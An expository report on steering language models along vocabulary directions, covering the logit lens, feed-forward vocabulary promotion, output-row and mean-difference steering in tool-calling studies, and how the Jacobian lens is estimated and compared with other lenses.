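# Steering language models along vocabulary directions, and whether it works the same way across models

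## Hidden states, word scores and steering

A language model is a neural network that takes text and returns a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process the text through a stack of layers and hold the intermediate results between layers as long lists of numbers. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside such networks, can change those numbers while the model runs and so change what it writes. One family of methods uses the model's own vocabulary. Each word has a direction in the space of intermediate results, and pushing the results along the direction for "elephant" makes the model more likely to write "elephant". In some experiments the push also affects the model's reasoning, as if the text had mentioned elephants.

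*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew, Pearce and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments of this kind on Anthropic's Claude models. A few months later, *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) compared word directions across 45 language, vision and multimodal models with public weights. Both papers rely on a few facts about how a transformer turns text into a score for each word.

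### From text to word scores

When a language model is given the unfinished sentence "She made herself a cup of", a tokenizer first splits it into tokens, which are whole words or fragments from a fixed list called the vocabulary. GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of the early interpretability work, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The language model then looks up each token in a table called the embedding matrix and gets a vector of d numbers, where d is 768 in the smallest GPT-2 and several thousand in many newer models. This vector is the first hidden state at that token's position. A hidden state is the vector that a transformer holds at one layer and one token position.

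The layers then revise the hidden state by addition. A standard layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier positions, so that the state at "of" can come to depend on "cup". The feed-forward network transforms the state at each position separately. If h(ℓ) is the hidden state after layer ℓ, and a(ℓ) and m(ℓ) are the outputs of that layer's attention and feed-forward parts, then

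h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ)

and, going back to the start,

h(ℓ) = h(0) + a(1) + m(1) + … + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ).

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the computation this way, leaving out the rescaling steps inside each layer. Researchers also call the sequence of hidden states the residual stream, because every component adds its output to a running total that later components use. The state at "of" starts as little more than the vector for "of". By the last layer, the model can compute from it that "tea" and "coffee" are good continuations and "gravel" is a poor one.

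That last computation has three steps. First comes the final normalization, which brings the vector to a standard length. One common version, RMSNorm, multiplies h by √d and divides it by its own length; another, LayerNorm, also subtracts the average of the d numbers beforehand. Next, the model multiplies the result by the output matrix, W_U, which has one row of d numbers for each token in the vocabulary. The dot product of a token's row with the normalized state is the token's score, or logit. Murphy and Brostow write it, up to a constant, as

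z(t) = u(t) · h(L) / σ

where h(L) is the last hidden state, u(t) is token t's row with the fixed parts of the normalization folded in, and σ is a scale that grows with the length of the state. A token therefore scores high when the state points along its row. Doubling the whole state changes nothing, because σ doubles too.

The third step, the softmax, turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total. Suppose a vocabulary has three words, and "coffee" has a logit of 3, "tea" 2 and "gravel" −4. Their probabilities are about 73%, 27% and 0.07%. If only the logit of "tea" changes, rising by 2, the probability of "tea" rises to about 73% and that of "coffee" falls to about 27%, even though the logit of "coffee" is the same. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, and raising one word's logit alone lowers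 the probability of every other word.

### Adding a vector to the hidden state

Steering means adding a chosen vector to a model's hidden states while the model runs, with its weights unchanged:

h ← h + αv

The experimenter chooses the vector v, the layer, the token positions and the strength α. In much of the steering literature, v comes from examples. A popular method is to take the average hidden state over text that shows some behavior and subtract the average over text that does not. For example, comparing prompts that a model refuses with prompts that it answers gives a direction for refusal, and steering along it makes refusals more or less common. The vectors in this report come from the vocabulary instead. Each belongs to one token, so the experimenter can get the vector for "elephant" without any example texts about elephants.

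At the last layer, the effect of a push follows directly from the logit formula. Replacing h with h + αv adds αu(t) · v / σ to token t's logit, as long as σ stays about the same. The effect of a push at an earlier layer is harder to predict, because every remaining layer processes the altered state and may amplify or undo the change.

The same value of α can have a larger or smaller effect depending on the layer and model, because the typical length of hidden states varies. Murphy and Brostow account for this by scaling v to length one, then multiplying it by the median length of the hidden states at the chosen layer. With α = 1, they add the result at every position from 16 onward in passages of 128 tokens. The added vector is therefore as long as a typical hidden state. If it is perpendicular to a state of that length, the sum points 45 degrees away from the original direction. This is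 a large change, which matters when interpreting later results that report successful steering.

Steering by adding a fixed vector is based on the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of hidden states. If so, the dot product of a state with that direction measures how much of the concept the state contains, and adding the direction increases that amount. The survey by Barez and colleagues gives many counterexamples to the strong version, that all concepts work this way, including features that spread over several interacting subspaces. The weaker version, that some concepts do, has decent support, partly from steering experiments. Directions matter more here than individual entries of a hidden state, because nothing in the transformer's design makes a particular entry meaningful. The same concept may therefore lie along quite different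 coordinates in two models.

Successful steering shows that the model's output depends on the steered direction. It is weaker evidence about how the model works without steering. Barez and colleagues point out that an added vector can affect several features at once or produce the desired output through a mechanism the model does not normally use. A direction that works on one task or kind of text may fail on another.

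### Reading a state through the output matrix

A vocabulary direction has two uses, which Gurnee and colleagues call reading and writing. Reading takes the dot product of a hidden state with a token's direction, which gives a score for that token without altering the run. Writing adds some amount of the direction to the hidden state, and the remaining layers continue from there. Reading came first, in a form that needed only the model's output matrix.

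In 2020 a blogger who writes as nostalgebraist noticed that hidden states have the same number of entries at every layer, so that one can apply the final normalization and the output matrix to a state from the middle of the network as easily as to the last one. This is the logit lens:

softmax(W_U · norm(h(ℓ)))

The result is a full list of next-word probabilities for each layer, as if the model ended there. In GPT-2, the first layers often gave nonsense or words that merely had the right part of speech, and almost never the input word itself. A decent guess appeared surprisingly early, somewhere in the middle layers, and later layers improved it. In a sentence describing GPT-3 as "an aut…", the middle layers favored "oreceptor" as the next token and later ones switched to "oregressive". The top-ranked token often stops changing before the last layer, and the remaining layers adjust its margin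 over the competitors. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) traces this pattern through several later studies and develops it into a "guess-then-refine" account.

Others have used the lens to look for steps of a calculation as well as next words. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026), for instance, measures how much probability the lens gives to the correct intermediate value while a model works through a polynomial problem.

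A weakness of the lens is that training fits the output matrix only to last-layer states. *The Latin Substrate* (2026) gives this as the reason early readouts can be badly calibrated, and limits its own analysis to the last ten layers. The lens works as well as it does because layers add to the state instead of replacing it, which tends to keep neighboring layers in similar coordinates. A model could still rotate its states from layer to layer and compute the same function, and then the lens would give meaningless readouts.

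In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found that the logit lens failed to give plausible predictions for the open models BLOOM and GPT-Neo, which, like GPT-2, are transformers that predict the next token. On the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo, it gave nothing interpretable before layer 21. Their tuned lens trains a small correction for each layer so that its readout matches the model's final output. Gurnee and colleagues object that such a correction tends to skip ahead to the final answer and miss the intermediate steps. Their Jacobian lens instead computes the correction from the average effect of the later layers.

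*PatchLens* (2026), a paper on interpretability tools for non-experts, explains that the logit lens shows information present in a state, which may differ from what the model will output and from what its later layers use. This limit applies even to a clean readout. A token that ranks first at layer 10 can drop out of the top ranks by layer 20. Testing whether the later layers use it requires editing the state and observing what changes.

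### How a model's own layers push toward words

If the readout drifts toward the eventual next word, something in the layers must be moving it there. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, traced part of this movement to the feed-forward networks. The output of such a network is a weighted sum

m(1)v(1) + m(2)v(2) + …

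with thousands of terms (3,072 per layer in the smallest GPT-2). The vectors v(i) are part of the model's weights and never change once training ends; the coefficients m(i) depend on the current text. Each term is thus a fixed direction that the layer adds to the hidden state in varying amounts. Taking the dot product of v(i) with every row of the output matrix ranks the whole vocabulary by how strongly that direction favors each word.

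Geva and colleagues took randomly chosen vectors from GPT-2 and WikiLM, a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, and asked graduate students in language processing to mark any pattern shared by at least four of each vector's 30 top-ranked tokens. One GPT-2 vector's top tokens included "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda", "burgers", "bar" and "sushi". The students could assign 55% of the top tokens in WikiLM to some concept, against 23% for random vectors with the same statistics. In GPT-2 it was 37% against 16%. Many of the vectors therefore favor recognizable groups of words, though many of their top tokens fit no pattern that the students could see.

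In a second experiment, Geva and colleagues tested whether a word becomes the top prediction because the layers push it up or because they push its rivals down. On 2,000 passages, with a larger 24-layer GPT-2, they took the ten largest terms in each feed-forward update and computed how much each one raised or lowered the word. When a word took first place for good, the strongest of the ten terms gave it a score of 8.5 on average. When a word lost first place, the average over the ten terms was only 0.1, which suggests that other words overtook it and little pushed it down directly. The researchers call this promotion, and it held through most of the network, but in the last layers of both models some terms pushed the leading word down hard.

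"Steered toward vocabulary directions" can therefore mean two things. A model's own layers add vectors that favor certain words to the hidden state, in amounts that depend on the text. An experimenter can also add a vector to the hidden state, choosing both the vector and the amount. In the same paper, Geva and colleagues combined the two. They picked ten of GPT-2's own feed-forward vectors that favored words like "safe" and "thank", and fixed their coefficients at a high value regardless of the text. On 1,225 prompts that tend to produce extremely toxic text, toxic continuations fell from 58.5% to 30.8%. The model also became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, with perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rising from 21.7 to 25.3. Banning a list of offensive words lowered toxicity by only a fifth.

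The evidence for the first sense is narrow. The study covers only feed-forward layers, not attention, and both models are small by 2026 standards. It also scores the vectors of every layer with the output matrix, which assumes, as the logit lens does, that a direction means the same thing in the middle of the network as at the end. That assumption is tolerable in GPT-2 but, judging by the failed readouts, would be much shakier in GPT-Neo.

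### What could make the effect general

Given that difference between models, the rest of this report is about why a push along a word's direction might work in one model, and whether it would work in others. One possible explanation is the architecture. Every transformer described here adds to a running hidden state and ends with a matrix that has one row per word, and perhaps any network built that way would respond. Another is training on text. All these models learned to predict the next token from large, overlapping bodies of human writing, and may have arrived at similar arrangements of words as a result. The effect might also be specific to one model's training, with its particular data, random starting point and later fine-tuning, in which case results on Claude would be a poor guide to other models. Telling these explanations apart means comparing models whose hidden states have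 different sizes, whose coordinates don't correspond, and whose vocabularies split the same sentence into different pieces.

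## Pushing hidden states along the rows of the output matrix

The simplest vocabulary direction is a token's own row of the output matrix, which anyone with the model's weights can look up without running the model. If the row is added to the hidden state at the last layer, a line of algebra gives the effect on every token in the vocabulary. Adding it in the middle of the network often has no effect, and the depth at which it starts to work differs between models.

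### What the push does at the last layer

Suppose an experimenter adds α times the row of some token s to the last hidden state. Token t's logit becomes

z′(t) = u(t) · (h(L) + αu(s)) / σ = z(t) + α(u(t) · u(s)) / σ

as long as σ, the normalization scale, stays the same. Every token gains or loses in proportion to the dot product of its row with the row of s.

For example, a model with two-dimensional states and three words might have the output matrix rows (1, 0) for "dog", (0.8, 0.6) for "puppy" and (0, −1) for "car". With σ = 1 and α = 1, adding the dog row to the state raises the logit of "dog" by 1 and that of "puppy" by 0.8, and leaves that of "car" unchanged. If the state starts at (0.5, −1), the probability of "dog" rises from 32% to 50% and that of "car" falls from 52% to 30%. The push toward "dog" also raises the probability of "puppy", from 16% to 20%.

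All three rows here have length one, so no word can gain more than "dog" from a push along the dog row. But real output rows differ in length. A word with the row (1.6, 1.2), which points the same way as "puppy" but is twice as long, would gain 1.6 from the push and could overtake "dog".

To replace one word with another, experimenters often add the difference between the two words' rows. Here "dog" minus "car" is (1, 1), which raises the logit of "dog" by 1 and lowers that of "car" by 1 per unit of α, but raises that of "puppy" by 1.4. From the same starting state, "dog" has a higher logit than "puppy" at α = 1 (1.5 against 1.2), but a lower one at α = 2 (2.5 against 2.6), so stronger steering does not always favor the intended word.

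The formula also holds σ fixed, which is accurate only for small pushes. Under RMSNorm, σ is the length of the state divided by √d. Adding a vector that is perpendicular to the state and just as long raises σ by 41%, which shrinks the original state's contribution to every logit by 29%. As α grows further, the logits approach a limit that does not depend on the text, √d (u(t) · u(s)) / |u(s)|, where |u(s)| is the length of the row.

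Even for small pushes, the added term depends on the text only through σ. A push along an output row at the last layer therefore raises the scores of certain words by a nearly fixed amount, so "dog" gains about as much in a sentence about tax law as in one about pets.

Han, Xu and colleagues (2023) noted in *Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models* that adding a learned vector to the last state has a similar effect to what they call a soft blacklist, a learned offset for each word's logit that is the same in every context. They instead change the output rows, replacing each row e(v) with e(v) + εWe(v), where W is a trained d × d matrix and ε sets the strength. Moving W to the other side of the dot product shows that this is equivalent to adding εWᵀh to the last state h, so the added vector changes with the text.

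In the GPT-2 model with 762 million parameters, the matrix lowered the measured probability of toxic text to 8.9%, against 15.4% for the soft blacklist, but the blacklist's text had lower perplexity. When Han and colleagues steered negative prompts toward positive endings, the matrix produced positive text 41% of the time, against 26% for the blacklist, and this time the matrix's text had lower perplexity. They also claim that an explicit calculation can transfer a trained matrix to a model of another size without new training, though this claim is about a learned style, not the row of a single word.

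### Why the same push can fail earlier

Suppose the experimenter adds αu(s) at layer ℓ, somewhere in the middle. Since layers add to the state, the added vector itself survives to the end. But every later layer computes its update from the altered state, so the updates change too:

change in h(L) = αu(s) + changes in the updates of layers ℓ+1 to L

The first term is the fixed bonus again. It is usually weak because hidden states in many transformers grow longer with depth, so a push scaled to a middle layer is small compared with the final state. The second term can be much larger, and it may not favor s. The failures of the logit lens suggest that a middle layer may represent the concept "dog" along a direction other than the output matrix's row for "dog". The later layers would then turn that direction into a high score for "dog", but they may not respond usefully to the row itself. The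 J-lens vectors of Gurnee and colleagues start from the row and correct it for the average response of the later layers.

*Tool Calling Is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters at each depth. A tool call is structured text in which a model names a function for other software to run, such as get_weather or play_music. The team gave each model a list of 15 tools and a request, and ended the prompt at the point where the model would write the tool's name next. For each tool, they averaged the hidden states at that last position over two example requests. They then subtracted the requested tool's average from another tool's average to get a mean difference.

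They then took a third request for each tool, which they had not used in the averages, and tried to make the model call a different tool. With 15 tools there are 210 ordered pairs. At each tested layer they added one vector, once, at the last prompt position, and counted how often the model wrote the target tool's full name. The vector was the mean difference, the output row for the first token of the target's name, the difference between the rows of the target and the requested tool, or a random direction. They scaled each vector to 0.7 times the distance between the two averages at that layer, so that only the direction varied. They also included the weights of the final normalization in each row, because the direction is noticeably different without them. On Gemma 3 4B, a Google model, the raw row has a cosine of 0.81 with the corrected one.

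The counts are for a version of the list in which every tool's name starts with a different token. For the column "without row part", the team removed the mean difference's component along the row difference, then rescaled the remainder to the mean difference's original length.

| Model and layer | Relative depth | Mean difference | Without row part | Row difference | Target's row | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
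| Gemma 3 4B, 16 | 48% | 6 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemma 3 4B, 20 | 61% | 108 | 101 | 37 | 13 | 1 |
| Gemma 3 4B, 23 | 70% | 170 | 101 | 203 | 171 | 1 |
| Gemma 3 4B, 33 | 100% | 187 | 1 | 210 | 210 | 1 |
| Qwen 3 4B, 21 | 60% | 9 | 9 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Qwen 3 4B, 24 | 69% | 123 | 103 | 69 | 47 | 2 |
| Qwen 3 4B, 28 | 80% | 183 | 147 | 175 | 133 | 2 |
| Qwen 3 4B, 35 | 100% | 188 | 2 | 210 | 210 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 12 | 39% | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
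| Llama 3.1 8B, 16 | 52% | 63 | 60 | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 19 | 61% | 121 | 110 | 72 | 57 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 22 | 71% | 160 | 130 | 197 | 150 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 31 | 100% | 165 | 1 | 210 | 210 | 1 |

In the early layers of each network, none of the directions works, including the mean difference. In the layers that follow, the mean difference switches many calls and the rows switch few. At layer 20 of Gemma, for example, the mean difference switches 108 calls and the target's row switches 13. The row difference overtakes the mean difference by about 70% of the way through Gemma and Llama, and between 80% and 91% of the way through Qwen. At the last layer, both the target's row and the row difference switch every pair, as expected from the logit formula when the bonus is large enough.

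A separate run with 100 pairs, a stronger push and the original tool names showed a similar crossover. At layer 23 of Qwen 3 4B, the mean difference switched 46% of the pairs and the rows switched none. At the last layer, the row difference switched 78% and the mean difference 67%. The team chose the layers with the widest gap after seeing the results, which tends to exaggerate the gap. But when they tested the same layers on other requests, the mean difference still beat the target's row in every case, for instance by 87 to 5 on Gemma and 108 to 33 on Qwen.

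So a row is a usable steering vector only in roughly the last third of these models' layers, and exactly where this starts depends on the model. Since all three models share the basic transformer design, this variation is some evidence against a purely architectural account, but the evidence is limited to three models and one task.

### How much of the mean difference is a push on the word

The mean difference partly overlaps with the rows. At the last layer, its average cosine with the row difference was 0.07 to 0.12 in base models and 0.12 to 0.24 in instruction-tuned models, which have had further training to follow requests. For random directions, it was 0.011 to 0.015. The average rose from 0.07 in the base version of Gemma 3 4B to 0.12 in the tuned version, and from 0.12 to 0.18 in Llama 3.1 8B. The two versions of each model share an architecture, so the later training must account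 for the increase.

These cosines are small, but at the last layer the part of the mean difference along the target's row produces nearly all of the steering effect. Wu and colleagues split the mean difference into this part, which has only 7 to 17% of the full length, and the remainder. They tested each on 30 pairs in five models.

- The whole vector switched between 50% and 97% of the pairs.
- The part along the row, at its natural size, switched none in four of the models and 7% in the fifth.
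- The same part, stretched to the length of the whole vector, switched 93 to 100%.
- The remainder switched at most 17%, stretched or not.

The whole does much better than either part at its natural size, and the logit formula suggests a reason. The remainder is perpendicular to the target's row, so it can't raise the target's logit, but it can lower the logit of the requested tool. The part along the row raises the target's logit, and together the two changes may close the gap between the two logits when neither would alone.

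In the middle layers, the overlap between the mean difference and the row difference hardly matters. Removing the part of the mean difference along the row difference eliminated 7 of 108 switches at layer 20 of Gemma, but 186 of 187 at the last layer. A stricter test removed the parts along the rows of all 15 tools. At the middle layers where the mean difference had its widest lead, 92 to 100% of its switches remained, while at the last layer at most 2 of the 210 pairs switched. A mid-layer vector can therefore change which tool a model names without directly favoring the first token of any tool's name, because the later layers turn it into a preference for one of those tokens.

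Because the last-layer push acts as a bonus on one token, it also cannot steer between tools whose names start with the same token. On the original list, four tools have names starting with "get". Steering a weather request toward get_news raises the score of "get", which the model was about to write anyway. The next token depends on the unaltered prompt, so the model finishes the name as get_weather. By the team's count, a last-layer edit with any vector cannot work on 45 of the 210 pairs for this reason.

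They also tested the bonus alone, adding a constant only to the logit of the target's first token. A bonus of 10 switched 3% of 30 pairs on Gemma, none on Qwen and 33% on Llama. A bonus of 20 switched 23%, 67% and 67%. Under the same scoring rule, the mean difference reached 80% on Gemma and 93% on Qwen. A bonus of 20 multiplies a token's odds by about 485 million, so the unsteered models were putting nearly all their probability on the requested tool. This comparison is weaker evidence than the one across depths, because a large enough bonus would put any token first.

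To check whether the models use this direction without intervention, the team took two requests that call for different tools and computed the difference between their hidden states. They then added either the whole difference or only its part along the mean difference to the first request's run. At 29 layers across five models, adding the whole difference closed at least a fifth of the gap between the two tools' scores. At those layers, adding only the part along the mean difference had 30 to 84% of that effect. Some of the models' own computation therefore runs along this direction, though much of it does not. The direction also seems specific to the model it comes from, since attempts to transfer a vector from one model family to another failed.

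### Embeddings from the input side

Some models use a single table as both embedding matrix and output matrix, but Llama 3.1 8B has separate matrices, so a token's input embedding differs from its output row. *AutoLexSteer* (Wang, Cowley and colleagues, 2026) steers from one word to another, such as from "treasury" to "bank", and uses the target word's input embedding minus the source word's as a baseline steering vector.

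Their own method, Hangman, is named after the word game. It gives the model lists of clues that point to a word without naming it, such as "money, finance, teller, account" for "bank" and "money, finance, bonds, reserve" for "treasury". The vector is the difference between the average hidden states for the two kinds of list. The team added it to Llama 3.1 8B at layer 11 while the model completed sentences, then did the same with the baseline vector, scaled to the same length.

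GPT-4o graded how far each completion had shifted to the target's meaning, from 0 to 2. Over 15 target nouns, the Hangman vectors averaged 1.28 and the embeddings 0.43 on sentences that already suggested the target, and 0.66 and 0.21 on sentences that suggested the source word. The embeddings also raised perplexity more on unrelated sentences, by 1.42 on average compared with 0.08 for the Hangman vectors. Tuning the layer and strength separately for the embeddings didn't help.

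One example shows what went wrong with the embedding difference, which produced the intended word with the wrong meaning. Given "The government moved public reserves to the", the model continued with "bank for safekeeping" when steered with the Hangman vector, but with "bank of the river, away from the rising flood" when steered with the embedding difference. A token has one embedding and one output row for all of its meanings, whereas a hidden state from the middle of the network also reflects the words around it.

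The result is only indirect evidence about output rows, but it agrees with the tool-calling study that input embeddings and output rows both steer poorly when added at middle layers. The two studies disagree about which layers can be steered. Wang and colleagues steered at layer 11, about a third of the way through Llama 3.1 8B, but Wu and colleagues switched almost no tool calls in that model with any vector at 29% or 39% depth. This may be because Wu and colleagues added the vector once, at a single position, while Wang and colleagues kept adding it as the model wrote. The tasks also differed.

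### Vectors that read as words but steer worse

Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, found that training steering vectors near the output does produce word-like directions, but that they perform badly. This is surprising if word-like directions work best near the output. The team took models that reinforcement learning had improved at tasks such as mathematics, science and coding, and trained the original model to imitate the improved version. They froze the original model's weights and trained only a vector to add to the hidden state at every token. With one vector at each of several lower and middle layers, this recovered over 85% of the improvement on most tasks.

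To see whether the vectors stood for words, the team applied the logit lens to each one, as if it were a hidden state. They then measured how evenly the probabilities were spread over the vocabulary, on a scale where 1 is perfectly even and random directions average 0.95. Vectors from the lower and middle layers scored close to random, and their top tokens were mostly word fragments and symbols. From about layer 26, the probabilities became more concentrated, and the top tokens included "Wait", "But", "perhaps" and "Alternatively", words a model uses when it reconsiders its reasoning.

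The diffuse readouts at the middle layers are weak evidence that those vectors are unrelated to words, because the logit lens can fail at those depths. But the performance figures don't depend on the readout. When the team trained a vector at a single layer, it worked well at lower and middle layers and poorly near the output, where the vectors read most clearly as words. The training signal was about as strong in both places, so a weak signal doesn't explain the poor results near the output.

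Their explanation is that, after a late push, few layers remain to turn a fixed vector into an effect that varies with the context. Near the output, adding the same vector at every token is close to adding the same bonus to "Wait" at every token, but reconsidering helps only at some of them. They tested this by letting the strength of a single direction depend on the hidden state at each token. Performance improved at all four late layers they tried. A control with the same number of trained parameters but a constant strength did not reproduce the gain. At the late layers, the learned strengths clustered near 0 and 1, so the push was nearly off at some tokens and nearly fully on at others. The matrix of Han and colleagues is similarly flexible because the vector it adds depends on the hidden state.

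This also explains the opposite result in tool calling, where steering worked best at the last layer. The first token of the tool's name, which appears at a known position, usually determines the outcome, so a fixed bonus on the right token is enough. Long reasoning needs different words at different points, which a fixed push toward a few words can't provide.

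## Finding a word's direction at earlier layers with the Jacobian lens

Output rows steer poorly in the middle of a network because later layers change the state before it reaches the output matrix. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, estimates the average effect of those layers and uses it to work backward. Given the direction that favors "dog" at the last layer, it finds the direction at an earlier layer that, on average, raises the score for "dog" after passing through the remaining layers.

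### The average effect of the later layers

Together, the layers after layer ℓ form a function that maps a hidden state at layer ℓ to the state at the last layer. Near any particular input, a smooth function is approximately linear, and its Jacobian J is the table of its slopes there. If the function maps d numbers to d numbers, J is d × d, and the entry in row i and column j is the change in output i per unit change in input j. Changing the input by a small vector δ therefore changes the output by about Jδ.

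In a transformer, a change to the state at position p can affect the last layer's state at p and at every later position, because attention carries information forward through the text. There is one Jacobian for each pair of positions p and q with q ≥ p. Gurnee and colleagues average all of them over 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each, drawn from text that resembles pretraining data:

J_ℓ = average over passages, p and q ≥ p of ∂h(L, q) / ∂h(ℓ, p)

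This gives one matrix per layer. The average includes later positions because a concept in the hidden state may affect a word the model writes much later.

To read a hidden state, Gurnee and colleagues put this matrix in place of all the layers after ℓ and then apply the model's usual last steps:

softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h(ℓ)))

If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, the formula becomes the logit lens. Using the logit lens therefore means assuming that the later layers do nothing. *J-Lens*, a blog post about a failed replication on GPT-2, describes using this fact to check the code. With J set to the identity, the Jacobian lens and logit lens readouts agreed to the last digit.

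The same matrix gives a direction for each word. If an experimenter adds a small vector δ at layer ℓ, the last state changes by about J_ℓδ on average, so token t's score, before the division by σ, changes by

u(t) · (J_ℓδ) = (J_ℓᵀu(t)) · δ

where J_ℓᵀ is J_ℓ with its rows and columns exchanged. The vector in parentheses on the right is the token's J-lens vector:

v(t) = J_ℓᵀu(t)

The dot product of v(t) with a small push is the average gain in the token's score. Among small pushes of the same length, the dot product is largest for the one that points the same way as v(t), so that push raises the score the most on average.

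The three-word model from the last section shows the difference this makes. Its output rows are (1, 0) for "dog", (0.8, 0.6) for "puppy" and (0, −1) for "car". Suppose that the layers between layer ℓ and the end turn every vector by 90 degrees:

J = [[0, −1], [1, 0]]

Adding the dog row, (1, 0), at layer ℓ produces (0, 1) at the last layer, which leaves "dog" unchanged, raises "puppy" by 0.6 and lowers "car" by 1. The J-lens vector for "dog" is Jᵀ(1, 0) = (0, −1). Adding it at layer ℓ produces the dog row, (1, 0), at the last layer and raises "dog" by 1.

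The early direction for "dog" is also identical to the output row for "car". The logit lens would therefore rank "car" first for the state (0, −1) at layer ℓ, although the remaining layers turn that state into a prediction of "dog".

A similar but less stark effect appears in real models. *J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article on the Hugging Face website, gives an example from the 34-layer base version of Gemma 3 4B and the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the logit lens, words like "been" and "not" rank high in the lower layers, "spider" and "legs" appear only after layer 26, and "eight" follows at layer 29. With the J-lens, "spiders" appears at layer 21 and ranks first from layer 22 to 24, before the readout shifts to "legs" and "claws". The model never needs to write "spiders" here, but it must identify the animal before it can say how many legs it has.

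### Estimating the matrix

Deep learning software computes slopes with a backward pass. The pass starts from one number at the end of the network and works back through the layers, computing that number's slope with respect to every hidden state. The pseudocode of Gurnee and colleagues uses this pass as follows.

1. Run a passage through the model and store the hidden states.
2. Choose one of the d coordinates of the last state, place a gradient of 1 on that coordinate at every position at once, and run a backward pass.
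3. Average the resulting slopes over the source positions. This is one row of the passage's Jacobian, for every layer at the same time.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the other coordinates, then average the matrices over all passages.

Step 2 can treat all target positions together because later text cannot affect earlier states. For a source position p, the backward pass adds up the effects of the state at p on the target states at p and every later position. The definition averages these effects instead of summing them, but if every pair of positions counts equally, the two results differ only by a constant factor, which the normalization in the readout cancels.

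Implementers usually leave out some token positions when fitting the lens. The fits in *Anthropic's J-Lens*, an engineer's account of the method's costs, skip the first 16 of 128 positions, where attention heads tend to place a lot of weight regardless of the text. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* skips the first four and the last one. The last position has only itself as a target, so including it adds a near-identity Jacobian to the average. Gurnee and colleagues tried several such exclusions and found no meaningful improvement.

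For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues use the second-to-last layer as the target, because including the final layer sometimes added noise to the readouts. They then apply the output matrix as if the final layer did nothing. Small mistakes in the choice of layer are hard to notice. According to the notes to the Olmo lenses, one version recorded the state entering each layer instead of the state leaving it. It therefore computed the neighboring layer's matrix, which had a cosine of 0.96 with the published one.

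Step 2 takes the most compute because it needs d backward passes for each passage. *Anthropic's J-Lens* reports 22 seconds per passage for GPT-2 medium, where d is 1,024, on one modest GPU, or more than six hours for 1,000 passages. For a DeepSeek coding model with 1.3 billion parameters, the lens in one *jspace-lenses* collection took about nine minutes per passage on a laptop and used only 40 passages. *Inkling J-space lens (n=250, all-layer)*, a lens for a large open model from Thinking Machines, took about 526 seconds per passage on a machine with eight H200 GPUs. Two such machines needed over 18 hours for 250 passages.

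Finding one word's direction takes less compute than finding the full Jacobian. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026), a paper on tracing predictions back to input tokens, points out that one often needs only the Jacobian's product with a single vector, which takes one backward pass. The J-lens vector for "dog" is such a product. Starting the backward pass with the dog row at every target position, instead of a single coordinate, gives J_ℓᵀu(dog) directly, with one pass per passage. The full matrix is worth computing only for reading the whole vocabulary or using thousands of words.

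One can also estimate the full matrix J from random vectors. If z is a vector of random signs, each +1 or −1, then the average of z zᵀ is the identity matrix, so the average of z(zᵀJ) is J. Each backward pass gives one zᵀJ. An estimate from a few of these is noisy, but averaging over more passages of text reduces the noise. Another collection named *jspace-lenses* uses this method for Llama 3.1 8B with 32 random vectors, while the exact method would take 4,096 backward passes for each passage of text.

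The number of passages needed depends on the layer. On Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues varied the number from 1 to 1,000 and found that the J-lens beat the logit lens and the tuned lens with as few as ten, and that more data improved it only modestly. The anonymous reviewer in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* concludes that, at ten passages, the method takes little enough compute to use even on frontier models. *Anthropic's J-Lens* measured the error in the matrix itself on GPT-2 medium and found that it was inversely proportional to the square root of the number of passages. The error at layer 4 was about four times that at layer 20, so layer 4 would need about sixteen times as many passages to reach the same precision.

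### Variants, and how the lens compares with others

Gurnee and colleagues also changed what the average measures. One variant keeps only the effect on the present token (q = p) and blocks attention between positions, which brings it closer to the logit lens. Another keeps only the effect on later tokens. A third holds the attention pattern fixed. The slopes from an ordinary backward pass include the effect of a changed state on where each head attends, and fixing the pattern removes this effect, leaving only changes in what the heads carry. They also tried the median over passages instead of the mean.

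These choices made little difference to how often the lens surfaced the right word. Aiming at the second-to-last layer and taking means gave a small improvement. Freezing attention could increase how much removing a word's direction affected the output. The small differences are reassuring for the readouts, but they come from only one model. *U-Space* (2026), a paper on uncertainty in language models, also compares the lens with the R-Lens of Blank and colleagues, which uses the same data and differs only in how it computes the gradients.

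To compare the J-lens with other lenses, Gurnee and colleagues wrote six sets of prompts in which the model has to work out a concept that is neither in the prompt nor the next word. They checked how high that concept ranked in each lens's readout, at any layer. The J-lens did best on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on questions that chain two facts and on word associations, and large on multilingual prompts, arithmetic with several operations, rhymes and misspelled words. The tuned lens came last. It recovered almost nothing on associations and rhymes, where it mostly showed the next token, a period or a line break.

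One of the paper's two-fact prompts needs the steps "color", "Mars" and "red". The J-lens shows all three in that order. The logit lens shows "Mars" and "red" in the later layers, but before 58% depth it gives fragments such as "vah". The tuned lens shows "red" from 38% depth onward, so an observer would see the answer early but miss the intermediate step "Mars".

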